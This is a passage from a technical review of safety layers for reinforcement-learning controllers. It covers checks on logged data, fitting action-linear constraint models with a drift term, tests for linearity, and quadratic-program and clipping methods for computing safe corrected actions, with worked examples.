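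The researchers tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing the unsafe records from the training data. FISOR, an existing algorithm, produced a safe policy in none of the tasks on its own and in 15 when combined with PROCO. "Safe" here means a normalised cost of at most 1, so these policies could still violate the constraint. With PROCO, the average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

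PROCO still needs logs with varied actions. It simulates violations using a model fitted to those logs, so if the effects of two controls can't be separated in the logs, they can't be separated in the simulated runs either. Xue and colleagues found that longer simulated runs made policies less safe in navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

### Checks to run on a log

An engineer can start by counting the records in each region of the state space, with a separate count for a band just inside each limit. The next step is to rescale each action component so that its full range equals 1, because eigenvalues depend on the units.

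For closed-loop logs, the Gram matrix should use only the part of each action that can't be predicted from the state. This part is the recorded action minus the prediction of a model fitted to predict actions from states. In the server-room example, this difference is zero, which correctly shows that the effect of cooling can't be learned from the log.

The smallest eigenvalue in each region, λ_min, then gives a rough estimate of the error in the safety layer's predictions. If an action lies a distance r from the typical logged action in the worst-covered direction, the standard error of its predicted signal is about rσ/√λ_min. In the earlier example, σ/√λ_min was 0.02, so at r = 1 two standard errors come to 0.04, which is most of a margin of 0.05.

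A region without records has no useful Gram matrix, but a neural network will still output a sensitivity there. One remedy is to train several networks from different starting weights, since their outputs tend to differ more where data are sparse. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of action-linear models on a million records, but it assumes sufficient coverage of states and does not use the differences between the models' predictions. Its safety margin depends on the average noise level that the models predict, so the margin does not necessarily grow where their predictions differ.

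As a last check, the engineer changes one action component on the machine by a modest amount and compares the measured response with the prediction. Amria and colleagues score this comparison with the response gain. They simulate several control sequences from the same starting state and in the same weather, subtract the average outcome, and fit a line that relates the predicted differences to the true ones. The slope is near 1 if the model responds to control by the right amount and near 0 if it barely responds. Repeating the exact conditions requires a simulator, but even a few step tests on a real machine can reveal that the predicted response has the wrong sign.

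### Adding excitation safely

If a log fails these checks, more varied data can be collected by changing the actions on purpose. Lazic and colleagues did this with a bounded random walk. At every step, each fan and valve moved by a random amount up to a set maximum and stayed within a range that historical data had shown to be safe. Limiting the step size protects the equipment from wear. Without historical data, the range can start small and grow. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats this option when it uses the same rule as an exploration baseline.

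A random walk can take a long time to cover a control's range. If the largest step is a tenth of the range, crossing it takes roughly 300 steps, and three hours at 30 seconds per step allows only 360. Google's server floor had many similar units that moved independently and shared model parameters, so a single machine would need more time or larger steps. A walk that moves too slowly also begins to resemble the fixed actions that gave Dalal and colleagues a worse safety layer.

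Raisch and colleagues compared a random walk with ramps and an on–off pattern that switched at pseudo-random times. The on–off pattern combined switching intervals of 20 minutes and 3.5 hours to capture the quick response of the air and the slower response of the walls. All three worked far better than ordinary records, and ramps gave the lowest average cost with every type of network. Ramps also pass through intermediate heating levels, whereas a pattern with only two levels can't show whether the response is linear between them.

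When a machine has to keep working, an engineer can leave its controller in charge and add a small random change to each output. These changes are independent of the state and of each other, which makes it possible to distinguish each output's effect from those of the state and the other outputs. Smaller changes require longer data collection, because halving their size quadruples the number of records needed for the same accuracy.

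Some of the excitation can take place in other buildings. Raisch and colleagues' networks controlled new buildings without deliberate variation there, though only in simulation. Amria and colleagues found that training on varied records from other buildings reduced the need for variation in the new one but did not remove it. With only ordinary records from the new building, the response gain stayed well below 1.

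Data gathered while the agent trains can also help, but not always. The Google controller that always chose the apparently best settings produced the least useful data of the three. A safety layer can similarly make data less useful near the limit, because each correction sets the action so that the predicted signal equals the limit. The state then determines the part of the action that matters most for safety, as in any closed-loop log. Adding small random changes to the corrected actions, only in the safe direction, would restore some variation without reducing the safety margin.

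## Fitting the linear constraint model and checking that linearity holds

Once the logs contain enough varied actions, an engineer can use them to fit the linear constraint model. Dalal and colleagues use this form:

c(s') ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here s' is the state after the action a. The term g(s)ᵀa multiplies each action component by its sensitivity and adds the results. For example, if one heater warms a room by 0.2 degrees per unit of power and another by 0.1, running both at one unit warms it by 0.3 degrees.

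### The network and its loss

Nobody has to measure the sensitivities beforehand, because training the network that outputs g(s) only requires comparing predicted signals with recorded ones. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise this sum over all logged triples (s, a, s'):

Σ (c(s') − c(s) − g(s)ᵀa)²

Dalal and colleagues found that a single hidden layer of 10 units was enough for zero violations in all four of their tasks, and that architecture made little difference. They saw no benefit from continuing to train the networks after reinforcement learning had begun. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving research, instead trains the model together with the policy, because the states the agent visits change as it learns. This requires a warm-up period, since an untrained model would make meaningless corrections. The agent has no reliable protection until the model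 is accurate.

The model is linear only in the action. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall for a time T at an angle θ to the direct path, and the action is its speed a. Its distance to the wall shrinks by aT cos θ. At any fixed angle, this decrease is proportional to the speed. The cosine is nonlinear in the angle, but the angle is part of the state, so the network can learn this dependence.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions, but the layer had to find each correction by gradient descent, which was slow, became unstable when the action components had very different sensitivities, and could stop at a local optimum. *FAITH* (2026) also notes that this search can take a lot of computation when the learned safety function is nonlinear and there are many action components.

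### Why the effect is often close to linear

Many machines have control-affine dynamics, which means that their state changes at a rate of

ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)a

where F(s) describes how the state changes on its own and G(s) describes how the action pushes it. Newton's second law has this form when the action is a force, because acceleration is proportional to force. By the chain rule, the safety signal then changes at the rate

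dc/dt = ∇c(s)ᵀF(s) + ∇c(s)ᵀG(s)a

where ∇c(s) is the gradient of the signal, the list of its slopes with respect to each state variable. This rate is exactly linear in the action, apart from a first term that does not depend on the action at all.

A digital controller holds each action for a time step of length T, during which the state, F, G and the gradient all change. The total change in the signal is therefore T times the initial rate plus a remainder of at most ½KT², where K is the largest second time derivative of the signal during the step. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) tighten the safety condition by a margin based on this remainder. They prove that if the controller satisfies the tightened condition at every update, the system also stays safe between updates. *CBF-RL* (2025) similarly replaces a nonlinear condition on the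 next state with a linear condition on the initial rate, which has a closed-form solution.

A model fitted to data can have a smaller remainder than one based on the initial rate, because the fitted sensitivity includes any part of the remainder that is linear in the action. For the cart with the braking-distance signal c = x + v²/2, the initial rate gives a sensitivity of 0.1v, or 0.06 at a speed of 0.6, and leaves a remainder of 0.005a + 0.005a², which can reach 0.01. A good fit gives a sensitivity of 0.065 and leaves only 0.005a², which is at most 0.005.

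More generally, suppose the second derivative of the next signal with respect to the action is at most M in any direction. A linear model that matches the true value and slope at some action a₀ then has an error of at most

½M‖a − a₀‖²

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance from a₀. Doubling the cart's range of accelerations would increase the largest error from 0.005 to 0.02.

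Shorter time steps also reduce the cart's curvature error. At full braking, the error is 14% of the linear effect with steps of 0.2 seconds, 8% with 0.1 seconds and 4% with 0.05 seconds. But a shorter step gives the action less time to change the signal, so the change is harder to distinguish from sensor noise. The layer's predictions also don't reach as far ahead.

### Contacts, saturation and legs

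Contact can make the linear model wrong even over very short steps, because bodies in contact can push each other but usually cannot pull. Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* that the motion stays continuous when two bodies touch, but its slope jumps. Before they touch, the slope can be zero.

For example, suppose a robot's finger is 2 millimetres from a glass, and each action moves the finger forward by up to 5 millimetres. A full move pushes the glass 3 millimetres, but a move of less than 2 millimetres doesn't reach it. A model fitted only to these shorter moves has a sensitivity of zero and predicts that the glass will never move.

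A common precaution is to trust a linear approximation only within an ellipsoid around the current action. Suh and colleagues show that such an ellipsoid is inconsistent with one-sided contact, and they add limits on the contact forces. Even these limits may not be enough. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) finds that a linear approximation of smoothed contact dynamics still has a significant error inside the restricted region. A plan based on this approximation used forces that the smoothed model applies before bodies touch, and it failed under the real contact rules.

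Saturation is a simpler problem. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 but can't exert more than half the force that a full command calls for, in either direction. A straight line fitted to evenly spread commands has a slope of 0.69, so it predicts a braking effect of 0.69 at full command, when the true effect is 0.5. The layer would then rely on braking force that the motor doesn't have. Recording the force actually applied, rather than the command, removes this error if the layer also accounts for the motor's limits.

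Legged robots make and break contact at every step, and the *GUARD* benchmark (2023) reports less accurate linear predictions and higher costs on its legged Ant robot.

### The missing drift term

The 2018 formula assumes that the signal stays the same when the action is zero. This holds for Dalal and colleagues' ball because the agent sets its velocity directly. A command of zero replaces any earlier velocity and stops the ball, so its distance to every wall stays the same.

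In the spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrust, and the ship keeps coasting without it, so the constraint value can change even when the action is zero. The 2018 formula leaves out this change, the drift term b(s). A larger network can't supply it, because the formula multiplies the network's output by the action. The layer still had no violations in these tasks, probably because damping slowed the ship and the margin covered the remaining drift.

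The cart shows how much the omission can matter. The figures below are a worked example based on the cart's equations, not results from a published experiment. At a speed of 0.6, the braking-distance signal changes by

0.06 + 0.065a + 0.005a²

The drift is 0.06, almost as large as the effect of full acceleration. Suppose the signal is at 0.98 and the limit is 1.

| Model | Accelerations it allows | True next signal at that bound |
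|---|---|---|
| Correct sensitivity, no drift | a ≤ 0.31 | 1.06 |
| Correct sensitivity and drift, margin of 0.005 | a ≤ −0.69 | 0.997 |
| Exact formula, including a² | a ≤ −0.65 | 1.000 |
| No drift, fitted only to records with a = −0.5 | a ≥ −0.35 | 1.02 |

The model in the first row allows the cart to accelerate when it should be braking hard. Adding the drift and a small margin for curvature fixes this, and the resulting bound is close to the exact one.

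The result is worse in the last row, where a = −0.5. The signal still rises by 0.029 because half braking is too weak to offset the drift. A model without a drift term attributes the whole rise to the action, so it estimates a sensitivity of 0.029 / (−0.5) ≈ −0.058 instead of +0.065 and predicts that braking is dangerous. The layer then reduces the policy's full braking to −0.35 but allows full acceleration, which raises the signal to 1.11.

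With a single action component, and ignoring curvature, the drift-free fit gives a sensitivity of

g + b × (average of a) / (average of a²)

The error disappears if the logged actions average zero, as in the earlier example of random accelerations. Operators' actions rarely average zero near a limit, because operators are usually trying to move away from it.

The remedy is to include the drift in the model:

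c(s') ≈ c(s) + b(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The network needs only one more output, and the loss is still the squared prediction error. A programmer can instead keep the original code and add an action component that always equals 1. The sensitivity to that component is then the drift. The policy can't change this component, so the layer must leave it out when it computes a correction.

Even with a drift term, the fit can determine g only if the logged actions vary around their average, which the Gram matrix in the previous section measures. If every record has a = −0.5, any b and g with b − 0.5g = 0.029 fit equally well, including pairs in which g has the wrong sign.

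The drift also depends on which physical action zero represents. Many programs rescale actions to a range from −1 to 1, so zero may mean a half-open valve. In a server room, the temperature drifts even when zero means the cooling is off, because the servers still heat the air. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) and *SafeRL-Kit* both reuse the drift-free formula, so an engineer who adapts their code should check whether the no-drift assumption holds for the new machine.

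### Modelling the signal or the whole machine

The models above predict only the safety signal. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) also model the signal directly but include a drift term. They started with an imperfect physical model of a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and defined a function that stays positive as long as the vehicle doesn't tip too far or too fast. They learned two corrections to the predicted rate of change of this function, one that depends only on the state and one that multiplies the action.

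The researchers run each experiment with the latest controller, then refit the model to the data from all experiments so far. The new controller takes the Segway into states where the model may be wrong, so they blend it with the original controller and give the new one more weight as their trust in the model grows.

The alternative is to predict the whole next state and compute the signal from that, which takes more outputs. For a quadrotor with nine state variables and four action components, the model needs 45 coefficients in each state, compared with five for a single signal with drift. The training loss also covers every state variable, so a model can have a low average error and still be inaccurate on the one variable that matters for safety.

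In return, a full model lets the designer change the safety signal without retraining, and a planner can use the same model. A full model can also represent some of the curvature. The cart's next position and speed are exactly linear in the acceleration, and only the squared speed in the signal adds the a² term. A full model that has learned these two linear equations gives the exact bound of −0.65 without a curvature margin, but the layer must solve a quadratic inequality to find it.

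In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a full model in simulation on a cart with a pole and a quadrotor. They gave their program inaccurate physical parameters, such as a cart mass of 1.5 instead of 1.0, and let it learn the difference. Their model combines fixed random functions of the state with learned weights and is linear in the action. They compared it with a model whose functions mix state and action freely.

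Finding a safe action took about 0.4 milliseconds with the action-linear model. With the mixed model, it took 2.5 milliseconds on the cart and 3.3 on the quadrotor. The mixed model required a general nonlinear solver, while the action-linear model led to a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also global. The agent also earned more reward with the action-linear model.

When the safety layer treated the linear model as exact, the system stayed safe throughout training in 19% of the cart runs and none of the quadrotor runs, over 100 repetitions. Zhou and colleagues then added a margin based on the errors observed so far, and these figures rose to 100% and 98%. The violations without the margin were small, so the model was roughly right. But the layer moves unsafe actions exactly to the predicted limit, where even a small error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

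*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits linear dynamics for the whole state, but only locally. When a proposed action would break its safety condition, the method estimates these dynamics from recorded transitions and finds the nearest action that leads to a safe state.

### CAPSULE

CAPSULE, the method of Narava and colleagues, learns a full model with neural networks before the agent starts training. Each model in its ensemble has three outputs that depend only on the state: a drift f(s), a sensitivity matrix G(s) and a noise level σ(s). The model treats the change in state, Δs, as normally distributed around f(s) + G(s)a with standard deviation σ(s). The researchers found that making the noise level depend on the action as well complicated learning and gave poor estimates from limited samples.

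For each record, the training loss is

‖Δs − f(s) − G(s)a‖² / (2σ(s)²) + log σ(s)²

The first term penalises prediction errors, but less where the model predicts more noise. The second term keeps the model from predicting high noise everywhere. An engineer who implements this formula should check the second term, because it is twice as large as the normal distribution implies for a single state variable. Minimising the formula as printed would make the estimated σ about 29% too small.

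CAPSULE averages each output over the ensemble and uses the averages to build a constraint on the action. It describes safety with a function h that is positive in safe states, such as C − c(s). The constraint is

h(s + f(s) + G(s)a − pσ(s)) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε

The confidence level is set by p, so a larger p means a wider margin. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining distance to the limit that one step may use. At α = 1, the constraint only requires the next state to be safe, as in the 2018 layer. The slack ε is normally zero but can grow, at a high penalty, when no action satisfies the constraint. The program finds the smallest correction that meets the constraint and adds it to the agent's action. A second network learns from past corrections and applies part of them in advance.

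The designer should use the uncertainty term pσ(s) to shift each predicted state variable in the direction that reduces h. Subtracting the term is cautious if lower values are more dangerous, as with a robot's height above the ground. For a speed limit, with h equal to the limit minus the speed, subtracting it makes the robot appear slower and therefore safer than predicted, so the designer should add it instead.

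Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated legged robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The robots earn reward for moving fast but incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. They trained each agent for a million steps, with five random seeds. They compared CAPSULE with TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, three algorithms that limit expected cost, and set the cost budgets of those three to zero.

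CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and far fewer than the other methods on Walker. TRPO-Lag earned more reward on both robots but broke the speed limit much more often. On HalfCheetah, violations rose for every method, because an episode continues even after the robot topples or exceeds the limit. CAPSULE again had fewer violations than the others and earned a similar reward.

Narava and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate violation counts, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly. The curves come from 10 evaluation episodes after each policy update, so they exclude violations that occurred while the agent was exploring. The results show fewer violations, a weaker result than the zero violations Dalal and colleagues reported on much simpler machines.

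The HalfCheetah result also appears to conflict with earlier evidence. In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) compared an action-linear network with a fully nonlinear one of matching size on the same robot. The agent learned with the nonlinear network but failed with the action-linear one, and they attribute the failure mainly to the robot's complex nonlinearities. Narava and colleagues found that their action-linear ensemble fitted the data about as well as a nonlinear one, and they attribute the good fit to training offline on a fixed dataset.

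Sung and colleagues judged the models by the reward of an agent that learned while its model was still changing, whereas Narava and colleagues compared the models' losses on recorded data. A low average loss does not show that a model is accurate for large corrections near a limit, so it remains doubtful that action-linear models suit the legged robots.

### Linearising a nonlinear model

An engineer can also train a nonlinear model and approximate it by a straight line only when the layer needs one. If ĉ(s, a) is the network's prediction of the next signal and a₀ is the action that the policy proposes, the approximation is

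ĉ(s, a) ≈ ĉ(s, a₀) + ∇ₐĉ(s, a₀)ᵀ(a − a₀)

The gradient ∇ₐĉ replaces the sensitivity vector. The prediction at a₀ already includes the drift, so the drift needs no separate term. The layer can still compute its correction quickly, and the sensitivity can now vary with the action.

The approximation is most accurate near the proposed action, but the layer uses it at the corrected action. Suppose the cart has a signal of 0.98 and a speed of 0.6, and the policy proposes full acceleration. Even with a perfect nonlinear model, the tangent at a = 1 gives a bound of −0.47 on the action, where the true signal is 1.011, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.011. This error is about twice the largest error of a line that touches the curve at a = 0, because the correction is large. Computing a new tangent at −0.47 and correcting again reduces the excess to less than 0.0002.

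Sung and colleagues' program computes a new approximation only when the old one's prediction differs from the nonlinear network's by more than a set tolerance. They use this to adjust actions against disturbances, but the same rule would work in a safety layer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* linearises a safety critic, a network that estimates whether a four-legged robot will avoid falling during the next several steps. Falls often begin with a bad foothold several steps earlier, so a one-step signal such as the body's current tilt gives little warning. A safety layer computes the critic's gradient at the proposed action, then changes the action only as much as needed to keep predicted safety from dropping too fast. The researchers warn that the linearisation error grows with the size of the correction, so they also train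 the policy to propose actions that need less correction.

Two versions of the layer were tested in simulation. In the first, the critic evaluates only states, so the layer has to predict the next state with a physics model. On rough terrain with strong pushes, this model sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety that did not occur, and the layer made unnecessary corrections. In the second, the critic evaluates the state and action together and learns their combined effect from experience. This version performed better under pushes and on unfamiliar terrain, but the first performed better when frequent random noise disturbed the actions.

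With the second critic, the robot completed more episodes than an unprotected agent or one with a learned one-step barrier. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best, while 50 steps made the critic harder to train and often too cautious. In a separate test, the critic predicted falls about 30 steps in advance on flat ground and 25 on rough ground, but it classified only about 60% of episodes correctly. A more accurate linearisation can't fix errors in the critic.

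Unlike the 2018 model, the critic also needs examples of failures, which here came from a simulator. For a temperature or a distance, a direct model with a drift term is simpler and easier to check.

### Tests for linearity

Dalal and colleagues support their linear model by citing the success of linear approximations in fields such as aircraft design. An engineer can get better evidence by setting aside some of the machine's own records before training and computing the residual for each, the recorded next signal minus the predicted one. A positive residual means that the model underestimated the danger.

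The next step is to group the records by similar states and plot the residuals against each action component. If the model is adequate, the residuals scatter around zero across the component's whole range, while other patterns suggest what is wrong.

| Pattern in the residuals | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same non-zero average at every action | Missing drift |
| Positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle | Upward curvature |
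| Opposite signs at the two ends, with a change of sign partway out on each side | Saturation |
| A sudden change of slope at one action | Contact, or a valve that starts to open |

The cart would show the second pattern. A model with drift, fitted to evenly spread accelerations at a speed of 0.6, has a residual of about +0.003 at both ends of the range and −0.002 in the middle. The average is zero, so checking only the average would miss the curvature. Adding squares and products of the action components to the model tests for the same problem numerically. If these terms clearly reduce the error on the held-out records, the effect is not linear.

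Testing one component at a time can miss interactions. Suppose a fan and a water valve each range from −1 to 1, and the temperature changes by

−0.2 − 0.1a₁ − 0.1a₂ − 0.05a₁a₂

The last term accounts for the fan cooling more when more cold water flows. If the valve stays at 0, the fan's effect is exactly linear, and if the fan stays at 0, so is the valve's. But with the fan at full speed and the valve at its minimum, the linear model predicts a drop of 0.2 degrees when the true drop is 0.15.

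The engineer should therefore also check the corners of the action range, where every component is at its minimum or maximum. If the true response never curves downwards as any single component varies, the largest underestimate is always at a corner. Saturation makes the response curve downwards, so the largest underestimate can be inside the range, as it is at half command in the motor example. The test therefore needs points there as well.

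The number of corners doubles with each action component, so the 12 control values of Luo and colleagues' cooling agent would give 4,096 corners. A simulator can check them all, but there are too many to try on a real plant. There, the engineer can concentrate on the combinations that the safety layer is likely to choose, starting far from the limit and gradually increasing the size of the action.

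Another check compares the linear model with a nonlinear network trained on the same logs, using Sung and colleagues' tolerance as the pass mark. This requires no new experiments and can cover every corner of the action space, but agreement is weak evidence of linearity where the logs contain no similar actions, because both models are extrapolating there.

The linear model can sometimes be kept after a failed test. Limiting how far the action may move from its previous value reduces curvature error if the model is fitted around that previous value, but the limit must still allow emergency braking. A different action variable may also help. For example, if cooling depends on water flow and the flow is a known nonlinear function of the valve position, the agent can choose the flow and a fixed formula can convert it into a position. If the residuals are small but not zero, the designer can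 add the largest underestimate to the margin. The average error is too small because the layer often chooses actions at the edge of what the model allows.

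## Computing the corrected action

The fitted model turns each safety limit into a linear inequality on the action, and the safety layer has to find the action closest to the policy's proposed action that satisfies them all. For a single limit, a short formula gives this action. But if two limits constrain the correction at once, or the correction exceeds a motor's range, the formula can return an unsafe action even when the model is perfect and a safe action exists.

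### The quadratic program

Let a be the action that the policy proposes and a* the corrected action. To keep the formulas short, let cᵢ be the predicted value of signal i at zero action, which is its present value plus any drift. The layer solves this problem:

minimise ½‖a* − a‖²

subject to cᵢ + gᵢᵀa* ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i

The double bars mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The problem is a quadratic program because its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. It has exactly one solution whenever at least one action satisfies all the constraints.

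The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions are a test for that solution. They give each constraint a number λᵢ, called its multiplier:

1. a* = a − (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …)
2. cᵢ + gᵢᵀa* ≤ Cᵢ for every i
3. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
4. λᵢ(cᵢ + gᵢᵀa* − Cᵢ) = 0 for every i

The first condition makes the correction a combination of the sensitivity vectors, because moving against gᵢ lowers signal i fastest. The second requires the corrected action to be safe. The third allows a constraint to push the action only away from its limit. The fourth sets the multiplier to zero for any constraint whose signal is below its limit, so only constraints that hold with equality contribute to the correction. An action that meets all four conditions is the solution.

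With one constraint, the formula follows in two steps. If the proposed action is already safe, λ = 0 and the action stays as it is. Otherwise λ is positive, so by the fourth condition the corrected action lies exactly on the limit:

c + gᵀ(a − λg) = C

Solving for λ gives

λ = [gᵀa + c − C]⁺ / gᵀg and a* = a − λg

where [x]⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, which covers both cases. The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit.

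For example, let c = 0.9, C = 1 and g = (0.2, 0.1), and let the policy propose (1, 1). The predicted signal is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, which is 0.2 above the limit C. Since gᵀg = 0.05, λ = 0.2/0.05 = 4. The corrected action is (1, 1) − 4 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.6), and its predicted signal is exactly 1. The first component changes twice as much as the second because the signal is twice as sensitive to it.

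### Choosing among several signals

Dalal and colleagues extend the formula to several signals by assuming that at most one constraint is active (has a positive multiplier) at the solution. Their layer computes λ for each signal separately and applies only the correction with the largest λ.

This rule can pick the wrong signal even when the assumption holds. Suppose the action has one component. Signal 1 is 0.2 over its limit with a sensitivity of 0.2, so the action must fall by 1. Signal 2 is 0.025 over its limit with a sensitivity of 0.05, so the action must fall by 0.5. Reducing the action by 1 satisfies both constraints and leaves only the first active. But the formula gives λ = 5 for signal 1 and λ = 10 for signal 2, so the layer corrects for signal 2. It reduces the action by 0.5 and leaves signal 1 over its limit by 0.1.

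The error comes from the last step of the published proof. For the inactive constraints, the proof relies on the corrected action satisfying them, but the formula for λ uses the proposed action, which may violate them. The corrected rule picks the signal that requires the largest change in the action, where the size of the change is the signal's excess divided by ‖g‖. If only one constraint is active at the solution, this rule always finds it, because satisfying all the constraints can't take a smaller change than satisfying any one of them. The two rules agree when all sensitivity vectors have the same length, as they nearly do for the walls around the simulated ball, so the 2018 experiments were unlikely to reveal the error.

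### When two limits bind together

If the solution has two active constraints, correcting for a single signal is not enough, whichever signal is chosen. Suppose the first example has a second signal, with a zero-action prediction of 0.98, a limit of 1 and g₂ = (−0.1, 0.1). The proposal (1, 1) leaves this signal at 0.98, so it breaks only the first limit. But the corrected action (0.2, 0.6) raises the second signal to 0.98 − 0.02 + 0.06 = 1.02, which breaks the second limit.

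To find the joint solution, treat both constraints as equalities, with a* = (x, y):

0.2x + 0.1y = 0.1

−0.1x + 0.1y = 0.02

The solution is about (0.267, 0.467), with multipliers of about 4.22 and 1.11. Both multipliers are positive, so the action passes all four tests. It keeps both signals safe and changes the proposal by 0.907, only slightly more than the unsafe correction's 0.894. The single-constraint formula can't find this action.

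*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows when it is enough to correct only the constraints that the proposed action violates. If the action violates just one, correcting it alone is exact provided that its sensitivity vector has a non-negative inner product with that of every other constraint. Lowering the violated constraint's signal then never raises another. In the example, the inner product is −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01, so the condition fails, and the layer can check this before it computes any correction.

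If the proposal violates several constraints, the layer can treat them all as equalities and solve for the multipliers. The result is the nearest safe action if no multiplier is negative and every other constraint holds. A negative multiplier means that a different action is the nearest safe one, because at least one of the violated constraints should not have been treated as an equality.

When the sensitivity vectors are all at right angles to each other, the total correction is the sum of the separate corrections. The ball in a cube is close to this case at a corner, where each wall limits a different velocity component. Even there, the 2018 layer corrects for only one wall at a time. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble in corners, probably because the margin of 0.1 left time to correct for the other wall at the next step.

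Correcting for one limit after another within the same step works slowly in the two-signal example, where the excess falls from 0.02 to 0.01, then 0.002, then 0.001. It can also fail badly. Cesareo and colleagues, who built the quadrotor layer CALOS, tested a cascade that first corrected the tilt, then scaled down the torque to satisfy a stability condition, then checked the tilt again. When the drone was far from its path and needed torque most, the scaling cut it to almost nothing. On a circular path that the policy had not trained on, the average sideways error was 0.35 metres with the cascade and 0.04 metres with a joint solution.

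### Limits on the actuators

Motors and valves have limited ranges, and many programs enforce these limits by clipping, which moves each out-of-range component of the action to its nearest bound. Clipping after the safety correction can undo part of the correction.

Suppose the zero-action prediction is 1.15, g is again (0.2, 0.1), and both components must stay between −1 and 1. The policy proposes (−0.9, 1), which gives a prediction of 1.07. The formula gives λ = 1.4 and a corrected action of (−1.18, 0.86). Clipping changes this to (−1, 0.86), which raises the prediction to 1.036, over the limit of 1. A safe action exists, because (−1, 0.5) gives exactly 1, but clipping reduces the correction to the first component without lowering the second to compensate.

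*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which clipping gives the exact solution. The safety limits and actuator limits must act along the same directions, and these directions must be orthogonal under the chosen distance measure. The simplest case is a system in which each limit involves only one action component. A limit on a temperature that depends on both a fan and a valve falls outside this case because it involves two components.

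A designer can check whether a safe action exists without solving the quadratic program. The lowest prediction within the actuators' range comes from setting each component to its lower bound if its sensitivity is positive and to its upper bound if it is negative. A safe action exists exactly when this prediction is at or below the limit. For components that range from −1 to 1, the test is:

c − (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) ≤ C

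In the example, 1.15 − 0.3 = 0.85, so the problem is feasible. It would be infeasible if the zero-action prediction were above 1.3. The earlier cart that couldn't stop in time correctly fails this test. With several signals, each must pass the test, but the problem can still be infeasible because one signal may require an action below −0.2 while another requires one above 0.2.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) combines this test with an exact method for one safety constraint and any number of bounded components. The paper develops the method for control barrier functions, but it applies to any constraint that is linear in the action. The method searches for one number, λ, instead of a whole action. For each trial λ, it shifts the proposal to a − λg and clips the result. As λ increases from zero,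 the prediction for the clipped action never rises, so the method only has to find the first λ at which the prediction reaches the limit.

In the example, the first component reaches its bound at λ = 0.5. As λ increases further, only the second component changes, and at λ = 5 the clipped action is (−1, 0.5). Unlike ordinary clipping, this method accounts for the bounds when computing λ.

The prediction falls linearly, and its slope changes only where a component reaches or leaves a bound. For n components, there are at most n such points if the proposal is within range and 2n if it is not. Exploration noise can push the proposal out of range. Clipping the proposal before correcting it can change the result, because the layer then finds the action nearest to the clipped proposal instead of the original one.

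The same method handles limits on how fast an actuator can move, since these only narrow the range for the next step. Autenrieb and colleagues tested this on a simplified simulated aircraft with four control surfaces, each of which could move by at most 0.02 radians per step. The pilot command was for an angle of attack of 0.39 radians, above the limit of 0.24. The aircraft reached 0.412 radians without the filter but stayed within the limit at every recorded step with it, and all 2,200 quadratic programs had a solution.

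Another way to keep the action within bounds is to blend the proposal with a backup controller's action. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed form for the smallest share of the backup that satisfies the safety conditions. The method works only if the backup action is safe. A blend of two actions within range is also within range, so clipping is unnecessary. In the example, suppose the backup sets both components to −1, which gives a prediction of 0.85. The backup's share is then 0.07/0.22, or about 32%, and the blended action is about (−0.93, 0.36). This changes the proposal by 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the exact solution.

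### Choosing a solver

Several safety signals with actuator bounds require a more general method. The table compares the options.

| Method | Is the result exact? | Work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Yes, for one constraint without bounds | A few multiplications |
| Shift and clip | Yes, for one constraint with bounds | At most n passes for n components, if the proposal is within range |
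| Enumeration | Yes | Grows rapidly with the number of constraints |
| General solver | Up to a numerical tolerance, if it converges | Varies with the problem |
| Damped pseudo-inverse | No | A few small matrix operations per pass |

Enumeration tries every set of constraints that might be active. For each set, the program treats the constraints as equalities, solves for the action and multipliers, and runs the tests above. No set needs more constraints than the action has components. CALOS has five constraints on a three-component torque, which gives 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 sets, and a graphics processor can check them all at once. A plant with 12 controls and six safety signals has 30 constraints, because each control has two bounds. A simple enumeration would involve about 194 million sets.

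Most of this work is unnecessary when the active constraints rarely change. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi et al., 2025) describes a program that starts each step by assuming the same constraints are active as at the previous step. If the resulting action passes the tests, it is exact. Otherwise, the program calls a slower solver. In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, with 54 safety constraints and 18 bounds, the program needed the solver at 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.7 times faster on average than the solver alone.

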